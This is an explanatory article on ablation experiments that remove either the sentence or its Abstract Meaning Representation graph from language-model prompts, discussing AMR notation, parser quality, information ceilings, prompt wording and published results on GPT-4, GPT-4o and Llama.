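# Removing text or semantic graphs from a prompt to test which one a language model relies on

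## Text, meaning graphs and the question of reliance

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents the meaning of an English sentence as a graph. The people, things and events in the sentence become nodes, and labelled arrows show who did what to whom. AMR took its present form in 2013, and for some years engineers built it into programs for translation, summarisation and question answering. More recently, researchers have put AMR graphs alongside the sentence in prompts for large language models, so that the model gets two representations of the same content. To find out which one the model relies on, researchers usually use input ablation, which means deleting part or all of one representation, running the task again and measuring the change in the output.

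Deleting the text or the graph from a prompt is easy, but interpreting the result is harder, mostly because the two have so much in common. Seeing how much they share requires looking at a graph.

### One sentence as a graph

"Obama receives Netanyahu" is a headline from WMT16, a standard test set for translation from English to German. Its graph looks like this in PENMAN notation, the bracketed plain-text form in which AMR graphs go into prompts:

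```
(r / receive-01
   :ARG0 (p / person
            :name (n / name :op1 "Obama"))
   :ARG1 (q / person
            :name (m / name :op1 "Netanyahu")))
```

Each opening bracket starts a node. The letter after it is a variable, an arbitrary name for the node, and the node's concept follows the slash. A word with a colon in front is a role, the label on an arrow to whatever follows (the documentation of Penman, a software package for reading the format, has a labelled diagram). The number in "receive-01" identifies one sense of the verb in PropBank, a catalogue of English predicates that also numbers each predicate's participants. Here ARG0 is the host and ARG1 is the guest.

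The variables matter when one participant has two roles. In "the boy wants to go", an example in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) Annotation Release 3.0*, the boy is the ARG0 of the wanting, and his variable appears again as the ARG0 of the going. The graph therefore makes explicit who would be going, which a reader of the English sentence has to infer.

AMR discards grammar on purpose, so "The girl adjusted the machine" and its passive version share one graph. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (Mansouri, 2025) also lists tense, aspect and the difference between "cat" and "cats" among the losses. "Obama receives Netanyahu" and "Obama received Netanyahu" would therefore have the same graph, and a translator with only that graph could not choose between German *empfängt* ("receives") and *empfing* ("received").

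### Gold graphs and parsed graphs

A gold graph is one that a person drew. The release from the Linguistic Data Consortium pairs 59,255 English sentences with such graphs. The term "gold" slightly overstates their quality, because the great majority had only one annotator each and, according to the release notes, some errors and inconsistencies remain. Annotation is slow and takes training, so few datasets have gold graphs. Most experiments use parsed graphs, which a program called a parser produces from the sentence and which contain mistakes.

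The standard score for a parser is Smatch, which compares two graphs. It breaks each graph into triples (this node is a person, that node is the ARG0 of this one), finds the best alignment between the two sets, and combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. In Mansouri's comparison of the graphs for "The dog chased the ball" and "The canine chased the toy", three of the five triples match, which gives 0.6. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) ran six parsers on the gold collection's 1,898 test sentences and got scores from 0.77 to 0.84.

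A high Smatch score can hide a bad error. *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the main study of AMR in prompts, prints the graph it used for the Obama headline. The graph represents the host correctly, but it doesn't identify the guest as Netanyahu. The guest is a person with an empty name, and "Netanyahu" is a separate node attached to the verb under a vague catch-all role. By Mansouri's counting method, the correct graph has 11 triples and the faulty one has 12, of which 10 match. This gives a Smatch score of 0.87, which is above the average of every parser that Kumar and colleagues tested.

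The quality of a graph affects how an ablation can be interpreted. If removing a parsed graph doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model may not have needed a graph, or the parsed graph may have been too poor to be useful. Using a gold graph mostly rules out the second explanation, but it means a much smaller test set.

### The prompt with both representations

Jin and colleagues call their prompt AMRCoT, after "chain of thought", the technique of having a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. They compare it with a text-only prompt, which they call BASE. For translation the two look like this:

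| | BASE | AMRCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Please translate the following text from English to German." | "You are given a text and its abstract meaning representation (AMR)." |
| Content | the sentence | the sentence, then its graph in PENMAN notation |
| Closing request | none beyond the label "Translation:" | the request to translate, plus leave to consult the graph "if it helps you" |

So the graph is an optional aid, and the model can translate well without using it. In other tasks, the prompt pushes the model harder to use the graph. For paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, the AMRCoT prompt includes a graph for each sentence and an instruction to explain what the graphs have in common and where they differ before answering.

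The table also shows that the BASE and AMRCoT prompts differ in their instructions as well as in the graph, so comparing them measures the combined effect of both changes. A cleaner ablation would keep the AMRCoT wording and remove only the graph.

That study used OpenAI models, from text-davinci-001 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, because the open models the team tried, LLaMA and Alpaca, could not handle the notation. All of these models are now several generations old.

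### Why anyone expected the graph to help

The expectation came from systems trained to read graphs. In *Semantic Neural Machine Translation using AMR*, Song, Gildea and colleagues (2019) built an English–German translator with two encoders, one for the sentence and one for its parsed graph, and trained the whole system together. With about four million sentence pairs for training, adding the graph raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 23.7 to 25.5. With only 226,000 pairs, the gain was larger, from 16.0 to 19.2. A German speaker also compared 100 pairs of translations on how well they conveyed who did what to whom, and preferred the one made with the graph 46 times and the one made without it 23 times.

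The quality of the graph also mattered. On *The Little Prince*, which has gold graphs, the system scored 15.6 without a graph, 16.8 with parsed graphs and 17.5 with gold ones.

Song and colleagues also trained a version that read the graph as a string of symbols, much as a language model does, instead of through an encoder built for graphs. Most of the graph's benefit disappeared. This version scored 17.3 when trained on the small dataset and 24.0 on the large one, the latter barely above the score with no graph. A small recurrent network from 2019 is a poor proxy for GPT-4, so this proves little about prompting, but it suggests that the gain depended on the graph encoder, which a prompt cannot supply.

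Jin and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. Let x be the input sentence, y the correct output, and r the representation from which a system works. One function, g, turns x into r. A second, h, turns r into y:

$$p(y \mid x) = p_g(r \mid x)\; p_h(y \mid r)$$

Their illustration is arithmetic. For "Three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve", g could leave the words alone or rewrite them as "388+12". The second choice makes life easier for h, since a program that adds numerals can be shorter than one that must first untangle English number words. The formal measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, K(h), the length of the shortest program that computes h. The ideal g is then the one that permits the simplest h:

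$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g}\; \min_{h}\; K(h), \qquad h: g(x) \mapsto y$$

That formula has two minimisations, and the argument depends on the inner one. For every candidate representation, the engineer picks the best possible h. Training a translator on AMR amounts to making this choice for AMR.

Somebody who sends a prompt to a finished model has no such freedom. There is only one h, the model as it came, and it may well get answers wrong. Its complexity is whatever it is. What remains is to choose the representation on which this particular h makes the fewest errors, where δ measures the distance between the model's answer and the correct one:

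$$g^{*}_{\mathrm{LLM}} = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(h_{\mathrm{LLM}}(g(x)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The two formulas may have different optimal representations. A model that has read a vast amount of English and hardly any PENMAN notation may do best with plain English, even if AMR would be the better starting point for a system built from scratch. This argument shows only that the two optima can differ, and nobody can calculate K(h) for translation to check whether they do. That is a good reason to run the experiment. When Jin and colleagues ran it on GPT-4, adding the graph changed scores only a little and mostly lowered them.

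### What the graph can and cannot add

A parser builds its graph from the sentence alone, so the graph cannot contain information that the sentence lacks, as Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) point out in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*. The graph can only make relations already in the sentence explicit. The corresponding theorem in information theory is the data processing inequality: for any function t, the processed input t(X) has at most as much mutual information with an answer Y as X does.

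The graph may still be useful. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define usable information as how much an input improves the best prediction available from a limited family of predictors. Processing the input can increase this amount. They give the example of an encrypted message, which is as informative as the plain version to a reader with unlimited computing power but tells any other reader almost nothing until it is decrypted.

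The case for including AMR in a prompt has to be that it makes explicit what a model has trouble working out from the English, such as who received whom. An ARG0 label might help with that, but it is redundant if the model can already work this out from the text.

Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, can never be negative, because they require the family of predictors to include ones that ignore the input. A fixed language model has no guaranteed way to ignore its input. It has to process a graph's several lines of brackets whether they help or not, and they may make its predictions worse, so a graph that adds no new information can still lower a score.

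Gold graphs are a partial exception to the rule that the graph adds nothing. In the Linguistic Data Consortium's collection, annotators also linked named entities to their Wikipedia titles, so that "US" and "United States of America" both point to the same entry, which adds knowledge from outside the sentence. Annotators must also choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence such as "John saw the man with a telescope", and may use the surrounding document to do so. This extra information matters little for most tasks, but the links could decide the result of a task about identifying entities, so the experimenter should remove them first.

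Otherwise, the text contains almost everything in the graph. The headline includes the two names, the verb and the roles from its graph, and it also gives the tense, which the graph lacks. When both representations contain what the answer needs, either can replace the other. Because of this redundancy, deleting one may leave the score unchanged, regardless of how the model had been using it.

### Usefulness, reliance and internal use

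People who say that a model "relies on" the text or "uses" the graph may mean any of three things, and an ablation measures some of them better than others.

- **Usefulness** is how much a representation improves the task score.
- **Reliance** is how much the model's answers change when the representation changes, whether for better or worse.
- **Internal use** means that the model's computation actually draws on the representation to reach its answer.

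Suppose a model answers ten paraphrase questions from the text alone and gets eight right. With the graphs added, it corrects its two wrong answers but gets two others wrong, so its score is still eight. The graphs have zero usefulness here because the score didn't change, but the model does rely on them because adding them changed four of its ten answers.

Jin and colleagues found that moving GPT-4 from BASE to AMRCoT improved 16 per cent of its answers on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset whose sentence pairs share most of their words, and made 20 per cent worse. More than a third of the answers changed, but the overall score fell by only about three points. On the WMT translations, the quality score also changed for more than a third of the outputs, while the total moved little. The totals alone would suggest that the graphs made hardly any difference. However, not all of the changes on PAWS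 show reliance on the graph, because the paraphrase prompt also told the model to compare the two graphs step by step, and a new instruction can change answers by itself.

Internal use is the hardest of the three to determine. In the made-up example, six answers stayed the same when the graphs were added. The model may have ignored the graphs on those six questions, or it may have read every role from the graph and, in the run without graphs, recovered the same roles from the English. Both would produce the same outputs. The four answers that changed are not much clearer evidence, because a longer prompt full of unfamiliar symbols can change a close decision even if the model follows none of the arrows in the graph.

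## Choosing a task and checking what each representation can answer

An ablation reveals something about the model only if the rest of the prompt still contains the answer. Suppose the task is to copy a phrase from the sentence, and the graph doesn't contain that phrase. Deleting the text makes the task impossible, so the score collapses however the model had been using the two representations. This result reflects the phrase missing from the graph and isn't evidence that the model prefers text.

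So before deleting anything, the experimenter needs a ceiling for each representation, meaning the best score that any reader could get from it alone. Let S(T,G) be the model's score with text and graph, S(G) its score with the graph alone, and C(G) the ceiling for the graph. The removal loss for the text, which is the fall in score when the text goes, then splits in two:

$$S(T,G)-S(G) = \big[S(T,G)-C(G)\big] + \big[C(G)-S(G)\big]$$

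Suppose a model scores 80 with both the text and the graph, and 50 with the graph alone, for a removal loss of 30 points. If the graph's ceiling, the highest score any reader could get from it alone, is 60, then missing information accounts for 20 of those points and the model's trouble with graphs accounts for the other 10. If the ceiling is 80 or more, missing information explains none of the loss.

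### What the graph leaves out

AMR's designers left out tense, number and articles, partly to make annotation faster (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013, *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*). The table combines examples from that paper with some from *Meaning Representations for Natural Languages Tutorial Part 2* (Bonn, Flanigan and colleagues, 2023).

| What the graph loses | Wordings that share a graph | A task that needs it |
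|---|---|---|
| Articles and number | "a cat", "the cats" | Translating into German |
| Tense and aspect | "ate", "will eat" | Deciding whether the meal has happened |
| Word order | "looked up the answer", "looked the answer up" | Copying out a phrase |
| Part of speech | "the boy destroyed the room", "the boy's destruction of the room" | Restoring the original sentence |
| Place of a negation | "doesn't think the team will win", "thinks the team won't win" | Quoting someone accurately |

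The wording of amounts changes too. Bonn and colleagues' graph represents "five bucks" as a monetary quantity of 5 with the unit "dollar", so it loses the slang word "bucks".

AMR does preserve names exactly, because it stores them as strings. It also preserves roles, which it is designed to represent. "Who received whom?" is therefore a fair question for either representation.

### Named entity recognition

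In named entity recognition, the model has to copy out each entity in a sentence, such as a name, date or amount, and give its type. Jin and colleagues used this task for their main ablation of text and graph because they could find gold graphs for it, and they expected AMR to help. The graph for one of their sentences, "the top money funds are currently yielding well over 9%", contains a percentage entity with the value 9.

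That determines the type but not the wording, because the same node would fit "9%", "9 percent" or "nine per cent". If the answer key has the whole phrase "well over 9%", a reader with only the graph also has to guess how the sentence expressed "well over".

Another sentence in the dataset mentions "four drivers", but its graph gives the number as 4, so a scorer that requires the original string would mark "4" wrong. The problem is worse for nationalities. Banarescu and colleagues' graph for a "Dutch publishing group" contains a country named "Netherlands". Jin and colleagues' prompt lists nationalities and countries as separate types, so someone working from that graph would probably get both the string and the type wrong.

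The highest score a model can reach from the graph alone therefore depends on the kind of entity. It should be high for people and companies and low for dates, numbers and nationalities. Jin and colleagues report a single F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for all entity types, so an unknown share of the steep fall they saw when they deleted the text is due to wording missing from the graph. An experimenter could avoid most of this problem by keeping only the names, or by accepting "4" for "four".

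### Translation

The best possible score from the graph alone is still lower for translation. Besides the tense, a German translator needs to know whether a node for "cat" means *eine Katze* ("a cat") or *die Katzen* ("the cats"), and the graph has the same concept for both. Even a good guess may lose BLEU points if the human translator, who had the original wording, chose differently. Banarescu and colleagues warned that AMR is heavily biased towards English and is not an interlingua, a language-neutral intermediate step between two languages.

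Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, gave three small open models the easier task of rebuilding English sentences from their gold graphs. Llama 3.1 8B did best when given five worked examples in the prompt, with an average cosine similarity of 81 per cent between its sentences and the originals. This measure compares numerical summaries of meaning, so a wrong article or tense probably lowers the score only slightly, and 81 per cent is far from recovering the exact words. Raut and colleagues point out that the models may also have seen the annotated sentences in training. If so, the figure is too high.

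Translation is still usable if it is scored on information the graph contains. For example, bilingual judges could check only whether the German has the right people in the right roles, which both the text and the graph specify.

### Position numbers that leak the word order

A proper AMR graph has no word order, and Banarescu and colleagues deliberately left out any links between nodes and words. The graphs that Jin and colleagues print have such links anyway. Nearly every concept is followed by a number, which is the position of the corresponding word in the sentence, counting from zero. Their example of a prompt with the text deleted uses "The relationship between Obama and Netanyahu is not exactly friendly". Sorting that graph by its numbers gives this:

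| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The | relationship | between | Obama | and | Netanyahu | is | not | exactly | friendly |
| Graph | | relation-03 | | "Obama" | | "Netanyahu" | | polarity – | exact | friendly-01 |

The content words are recovered in their original order, with gaps where the four short words were. Most English speakers could fill in those gaps, so deleting the text from this prompt removes much less information than it seems to.

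A careful reader can use the position numbers to repair a parsing error. In the faulty graph for "Obama receives Netanyahu", the unnamed guest and the stray "Netanyahu" node both have position 2, so the reader could match them up. But a reader could also mistake a position number for data. In the money-fund example, the 10 beside the percentage entity looks like the yield but is the position of the "%" sign.

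It is unclear whether GPT-4 used these numbers. If it did, they probably raised its score when the text was removed, making the text look less important than it was. Raut and colleagues also print a parsed graph with position numbers, written after a tilde, while Nguyen and colleagues print theirs without them. The experimenter should remove position numbers before measuring a ceiling, without removing real quantities. For example, ":quant 10 25" in one of the printed graphs means ten laps, and 25 is the position of the "10".

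### Idioms

AMR captures the figurative meaning of some idioms but represents many others literally. Bonn and colleagues show "lining his pockets" as a single concept, line-pocket-02. In Jin and colleagues' example, "Her swan song disappointed her fans", the graph has a song with "swan" as its modifier.

Graph similarity can be misleading in paraphrase detection. Suppose a model must choose between two possible paraphrases of "Her swan song disappointed her fans": "Her final performance disappointed her fans," which is correct, and "Her bird song disappointed her fans." The bird-song graph differs from the original by one node, so nine of its ten triples match, for a Smatch score of 0.9. The correct paraphrase matches on only seven of ten. A model that follows an instruction to compare the graphs will therefore tend to pick the wrong sentence.

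Jin and colleagues built two datasets. For GoldSlang-ComposedAMR, they took idioms with paraphrases from an existing collection and used a parser to produce the graphs. For GoldAMR-ComposedSlang, they started from sentences with gold graphs. GPT-3.5 picked out the sentences with slang, and people checked its selections. GPT-3.5 also wrote a paraphrase and a non-paraphrase of each sentence and edited the gold graphs to fit the new sentences, so only the original sentence in each pair has a gold graph.

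| Dataset | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4, AMRCoT | Drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldSlang-ComposedAMR | 86.8 | 80.2 | 6.6 | 0.001 |
| GoldAMR-ComposedSlang | 77.7 | 68.9 | 8.8 | 0.13 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the AMRCoT prompt made no difference. Only the smaller of the two drops has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger drop could be due to chance, so at most it suggests the direction of the effect.

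These drops probably occurred because the literal graph, or the instruction to compare graphs, led GPT-4 away from a reading it could get from the text. Missing information can't explain them, since the text was in the prompt throughout. The graph also contains both words of "swan song", and a reader who knows the idiom can put them back together. In an ablation, idioms can therefore lower the score with both representations present. Every removal loss is measured from that score, so it makes sense to analyse idioms separately.

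### Gold graphs or parsed graphs

The experimenter also has to choose between gold and parsed graphs. Only some of the gold graphs in the AMR collection are usable, because each test sentence also needs a gold answer to the task. Jin and colleagues looked for sentences that appear in both the AMR collection and OntoNotes 5.0, which has named-entity labels, and found 131.

On those 131 sentences, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 60.51 from the text alone. Adding gold graphs raised it by 0.03 and adding parsed graphs by 1.91, but neither gain was significant (p = 0.99 and p = 0.62). The scores with the two kinds of graph didn't differ significantly either.

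Jin and colleagues admit that the sample is too small to detect an effect of reasonable size, but they still take the result as some evidence that better parsers wouldn't help much. This inference is weak because the test could easily have missed a real benefit from better graphs. The p-value implies that the gain from parsed graphs has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 9.

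Parsers now score about as well as people on Smatch, the usual measure. Banarescu and colleagues compared expert annotators' graphs with an agreed version and found average scores of 0.83 on news and 0.79 on web text. Newly trained annotators agreed with each other at 0.71. The parsers that Kumar and colleagues tested scored in much the same range, and the kind that Jin and colleagues used scored 0.81.

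But a graph with a good Smatch score can still contain a serious error, as the Obama graph does. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for such errors in a strong parser's output and repair them. In one case, the parser's graph had the teacher leaving instead of the student. The system made repairs in 6 per cent of sentences from the standard AMR test set and in 31 per cent of GrAPES, a set of constructions that parsers find hard. On the GrAPES sentences that the system consistently flagged, the repairs raised Smatch by 11 per cent and SemBLEU, which compares longer chains of nodes, by 22 per cent. Smatch scores each link separately, so a single wrong link barely lowers the score, even if it changes who did what.

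Those are the errors that matter if the task is about roles. The 6 per cent is probably also optimistic for other material, because the parser was trained on text from the same collection as the test sentences.

Asking a general language model for the graphs is riskier. *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 produced an acceptable graph for about one sentence in ten, even when given five examples. *GPT makes a poor AMR parser* (Li and Fowlie, 2025) reports a Smatch score of 0.60 at best for GPT-4o, and Kumar and colleagues got only 0.12 from Qwen3-32B without any training on AMR. These models are old or fairly small, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better, but anyone using one as a parser should first check its output against gold graphs.

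One easy filter is to have the parser produce several candidate graphs for each sentence and drop the sentences whose candidates disagree most. Kumar and colleagues found that, for the best parser, this achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that perfect filtering would bring. Correcting the graphs by hand is more reliable. Banarescu and colleagues put the time at one to three minutes per graph, compared with seven to ten for creating a new one, so a trained annotator could correct 300 parsed graphs in 5 to 15 hours. That would give more than twice as many sentences as Jin and colleagues had.

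### Setting the ceilings

Nobody can directly observe the ceiling, the highest score possible from the graph alone. A model's score is only a lower bound, because a better model might recover more. In Raut and colleagues' results on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, Llama 3.1 scored 48 from the graphs alone with three examples in the prompt and 26 with five. The graphs contained the same information both times, so a ceiling estimated from the five-example run would have been far too low.

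Human accuracy is an imperfect benchmark too. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) compares people and language models on problems in English and in an abstract notation (not AMR). People got 85.0 per cent right in English and 74.0 per cent in the notation. The models averaged 95.1 and 79.7 per cent, so the human scores were not an upper limit. Still, people were also less accurate with the unfamiliar notation, so the upper limit for AMR should be estimated from readers who know it well.

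A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Remove position numbers and Wikipedia links from the graphs, and correct parsing errors in at least the sample used for the check.
2. Draw perhaps 200 test items. Have people trained in AMR answer them from the graph alone, and have different people answer them from the text alone, so that nobody sees both versions of an item.
3. Train a model to answer from the graph alone, using separate examples, and test it on the same items. Train another on the text alone.
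4. Score all the answers with the rule planned for the ablation. If graph readers lose points for "4" instead of "four", change the rule or the task.
5. Record how often readers are right with neither representation, since some questions are easy to guess.
6. Take the best score from each representation as its provisional ceiling, and raise it if any later reader does better.
7. Run the ablation on all the items, then again on those that readers answered correctly from the text alone and from the graph alone. The second set will be smaller and easier, but a loss there is much harder to blame on missing information.

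## Removing one representation completely

The simplest ablation deletes a whole representation. With a text and a graph, there are four possible prompts: both, text only, graph only, and neither. A complete test runs all four on the same items.

| Prompt | What the model gets besides the instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | sentence and graph | S(T,G) |
| Text only | sentence | S(T) |
| Graph only | graph | S(G) |
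| Neither | no sentence, no graph | S(∅) |

The removal loss is S(T,G) − S(G) for the text and S(T,G) − S(T) for the graph. Neither formula uses the fourth prompt, which contains neither text nor graph, and this is probably why researchers leave it out. But its score, S(∅), is the baseline for every gain, and it can be well above zero. A model that gives the same answer to every yes/no question gets half of them right if the two answers are equally common. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a model may know some answers without being given the text or graph. In translation, S(∅) should be close to zero.

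All four prompts must keep everything other than the text and the graph. In Pubmed45, a biomedical dataset, the model judges whether a sentence supports a particular interaction between molecules, and the prompt lists that interaction on its own line. Deleting that line along with the sentence would remove the question as well as the text.

### Leaving an empty slot or rewriting the prompt

Jin and colleagues removed a representation by leaving its slot in the prompt empty. When they removed the graph from their translation prompt, they kept the statement that an AMR would be provided and the suggestion to consult it, but left nothing after the label "AMR:". When they removed the text, they left a blank after "Text:", followed by the graph and a request to translate the text from English to German.

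Leaving a slot in the prompt empty keeps the instructions the same, so only the content differs between runs. But the instructions then refer to content that is missing. A model could reasonably reply that there is no text to translate. That reply would score about zero, and the experimenter would record a large removal loss for the text even if the model could have translated from the graph. In paraphrase detection, where the AMRCoT prompt asks for a comparison of two graphs, a model given two empty slots might make up graphs and compare those.

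Raut and colleagues rewrote the prompt instead. They removed the sentence about AMR from the text-only version, and in the graph-only version they told the model to treat the graph as the context. Every prompt makes sense, but the wording changes along with the content, as it does between BASE and AMRCoT.

Running the text-only condition both ways separates the two effects:

$$S_{\text{AMRCoT}}(T,G)-S_{\text{BASE}}(T)=\big[S_{\text{AMRCoT}}(T,G)-S_{\text{AMRCoT}}(T)\big]+\big[S_{\text{AMRCoT}}(T)-S_{\text{BASE}}(T)\big]$$

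Suppose a model scores 78 with BASE, 76 with the AMRCoT wording and an empty graph slot, and 75 with the graph filled in. Then only one of the three points lost is due to the graph, and the other two are due to the wording, including its reference to a missing graph.

A third option is to use wording that fits every condition. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) uses a template that asks whether a hypothesis follows from a premise and never mentions AMR. The slots after "Premise:" and "Hypothesis:" hold sentences, graphs or both, so the wording stays accurate without changes when one representation is removed. However, the model gets the graphs in PENMAN notation without any explanation, which may lower the graph-only score.

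A neutral template is the best default for a new experiment, perhaps with one line explaining the notation in all four prompts. With any method, it's worth counting refusals and requests for the missing text separately from wrong answers.

### Five tasks on GPT-4

For their main results, Jin and colleagues compared BASE with AMRCoT on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using parsed graphs. Besides PAWS, WMT16 and Pubmed45, they used Logic, where the model names the fallacy in an argument, and SPIDER, where it turns a question into a database query. The scores are F1 for PAWS, Logic and Pubmed45, BLEU for WMT16, and the dataset's official score for SPIDER.

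| Dataset | Items | Text only | Change with graph | p-value | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 8,000 | 78.25 | −3.04 | 0.00000005 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| WMT16 | 5,999 | 27.52 | −0.83 | 0.07 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Logic | 2,449 | 55.61 | −0.49 | 0.73 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Pubmed45 | 5,000 | 39.65 | −3.87 | 0.03 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| SPIDER | 8,034 | 43.78 | +0.61 | 0.44 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Only the drops on PAWS and Pubmed45 are statistically significant. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out on PAWS, but on Pubmed45 the graph prompt hurt more than twice as many items as it helped.

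The p-values for Logic and SPIDER match a t-test that treats the two runs as separate samples. Both runs used the same items, so this discards information that a paired test would use. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the items whose result changed. On SPIDER, about 397 items improved and 348 got worse, which gives a p-value of about 0.07 instead of 0.44. On Logic, about 48 improved and 60 got worse, and the p-value falls from 0.73 to about 0.25. Neither result becomes significant, but a paired test could easily change whether a closer result is significant.

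The shares of items helped and hurt aren't comparable across tasks. A translation counts as helped or hurt if its score changes at all, so swapping one synonym for another is enough. A Logic answer counts as changed only if it goes from right to wrong or the reverse. With 13 fallacies to choose from, GPT-4 could have switched from one wrong fallacy to another on many items, and the table wouldn't show it. Some of the difference between PAWS and Logic may also come from the instructions, since the Logic prompt, unlike the PAWS one, included an instruction to give only the answer.

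Jin and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which items the graph would help. The best one, based on the language model BERT, had an F1 score of 34, compared with 16 for random guessing. They suggest that the classifier may need more training data, or that many of the changes are noise.

Earlier OpenAI models mostly did worse with the graph too. On translation, text-davinci-001 lost 4.2 points on spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, while GPT-3.5 lost 0.4 and GPT-4 lost 0.7. The later models may have been better at coping with an unnecessary graph. Nguyen and colleagues have since tested fine-tuned models on 13 tasks and also found no consistent benefit from graphs.

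### GPT-4o and the shift towards "No"

Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o on natural language inference, where the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. They used about 10,000 pairs from MNLI, a general collection, and HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs that other researchers generated from templates to detect models that judge by shared words. For example, "The judge and the president advised the scientist" entails "The judge advised the scientist" but not "The scientist advised the judge", even though the premise contains all the words in both.

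| GPT-4o, no worked examples | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Extra "No" answers, MNLI | Extra "No" answers, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.91 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2,274 | 1,759 |
| Graph only | 0.68 | 0.70 | 2,848 | 1,393 |

Adding the graph lowered the score by 16 points on MNLI and raised it by 5 on HANS. Results were similar with five worked examples in the prompt.

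Min and colleagues argue that the graph exaggerates small differences between the premise and the hypothesis, pushing GPT-4o towards "No" rather than improving its understanding. This helps on HANS, where the traps are pairs that look alike but don't entail each other, but it hurts on MNLI. In one MNLI pair, the premise is that everything you're looking for is available at a mall, and the hypothesis is that everything can be found there. The meanings match, but the graphs score only 27.7 out of 100 for similarity on a version of Smatch. Across the data, a regression by Min and colleagues suggested that graph similarity influenced the answers more than the correct label did.

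Their published figures allow a closer check. Let a be the change in the number of right answers on entailing pairs and b the change on all other pairs. The change in total right answers is a + b. Since "No" is wrong on entailing pairs and right on the others, the number of extra "No" answers is b − a. Solving for a and b gives:

| Change from text only | Right answers on entailing pairs | Right answers on other pairs |
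|---|---|---|
| MNLI, both | −1,940 | +340 |
| MNLI, graph only | −2,570 | +270 |
| HANS, both | −130 | +1,630 |
| HANS, graph only | −2,500 | −1,100 |

These figures are approximate because the accuracies have only two decimal places. The HANS figures could be off by about 150 and the MNLI figures by about 50.

The MNLI results fit this account well. Nearly all the drop in accuracy is on entailing pairs, which make up about a third of the data. GPT-4o got well over half of these pairs wrong when the prompt included the graphs.

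The HANS result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's extra "No" answers were almost all on non-entailing pairs, where "No" is correct. If it had switched to "No" indiscriminately, it should have got many entailing pairs wrong too, and its score would have fallen, because at most about a quarter of its original "Yes" answers were wrong. The graph may have pushed GPT-4o towards "No" only where it was already unsure, or it may have helped GPT-4o work out who advised whom. Comparing entailing and non-entailing pairs whose graphs are equally similar would help to decide between these explanations.

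On HANS, GPT-4o got worse on both kinds of pair when it was given only the graphs, so it was worse at telling them apart. A shift towards "No" cannot explain this result either.

### Short and long contexts

Raut and colleagues ran every prompt except "neither" on small open models. They concluded that graphs tend to hurt performance on short contexts and can help on long ones. The table has their results for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD 2.0, where contexts are short passages, and on SAMSum, where the task is to summarise a dialogue. SQuAD scores are F1, and SAMSum scores are the cosine similarity between the model's summary and a human one.

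| Dataset | Worked examples | Text only | Both | Graph only | Removal loss, text | Removal loss, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0 | 55 | 49 | 18 | 31 | −6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 3 | 59 | 52 | 48 | 4 | −7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 5 | 59 | 49 | 26 | 23 | −10 |
| SAMSum | 0 | 66 | 76 | 60 | 16 | 10 |
| SAMSum | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 0 | 1 |
| SAMSum | 5 | 78 | 79 | 67 | 12 | 1 |

The evidence that the graph helps with long contexts comes mostly from Llama's ten-point gain on SAMSum without worked examples. Three examples raised Llama's text-only score by 12 points, and adding the graph then raised it by only one more. Perhaps the graph had mainly helped Llama produce the right sort of summary, which examples do just as well. The other two models gained at most one point from the graph on SAMSum and usually lost a few.

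Results on other long contexts don't support the claim either. On HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten documents, adding graphs didn't improve on text alone, which Raut and colleagues suggest is because the individual documents are short. On DocNLI, which tests inference from whole documents, the best prompt depended on the number of examples. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o with both representations did slightly better on MNLI pairs of more than 80 words, but worse than with text alone at most lengths.

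The removal losses in the table also vary widely with the number of examples. On SQuAD, the loss from removing the text is 31 with zero examples, 4 with three and 23 with five. With three examples, text alone gives the best score, and the loss is small partly because including the graph lowers the score with both. Someone who ran only that version might wrongly conclude that Llama barely needs the text. The published three-example SAMSum row may contain a copying error, because all five metrics for graph only are identical to those for both, and the graph-only score is much lower with zero or five examples. Taken at face value, that row would suggest that either representation can almost perfectly replace the other.

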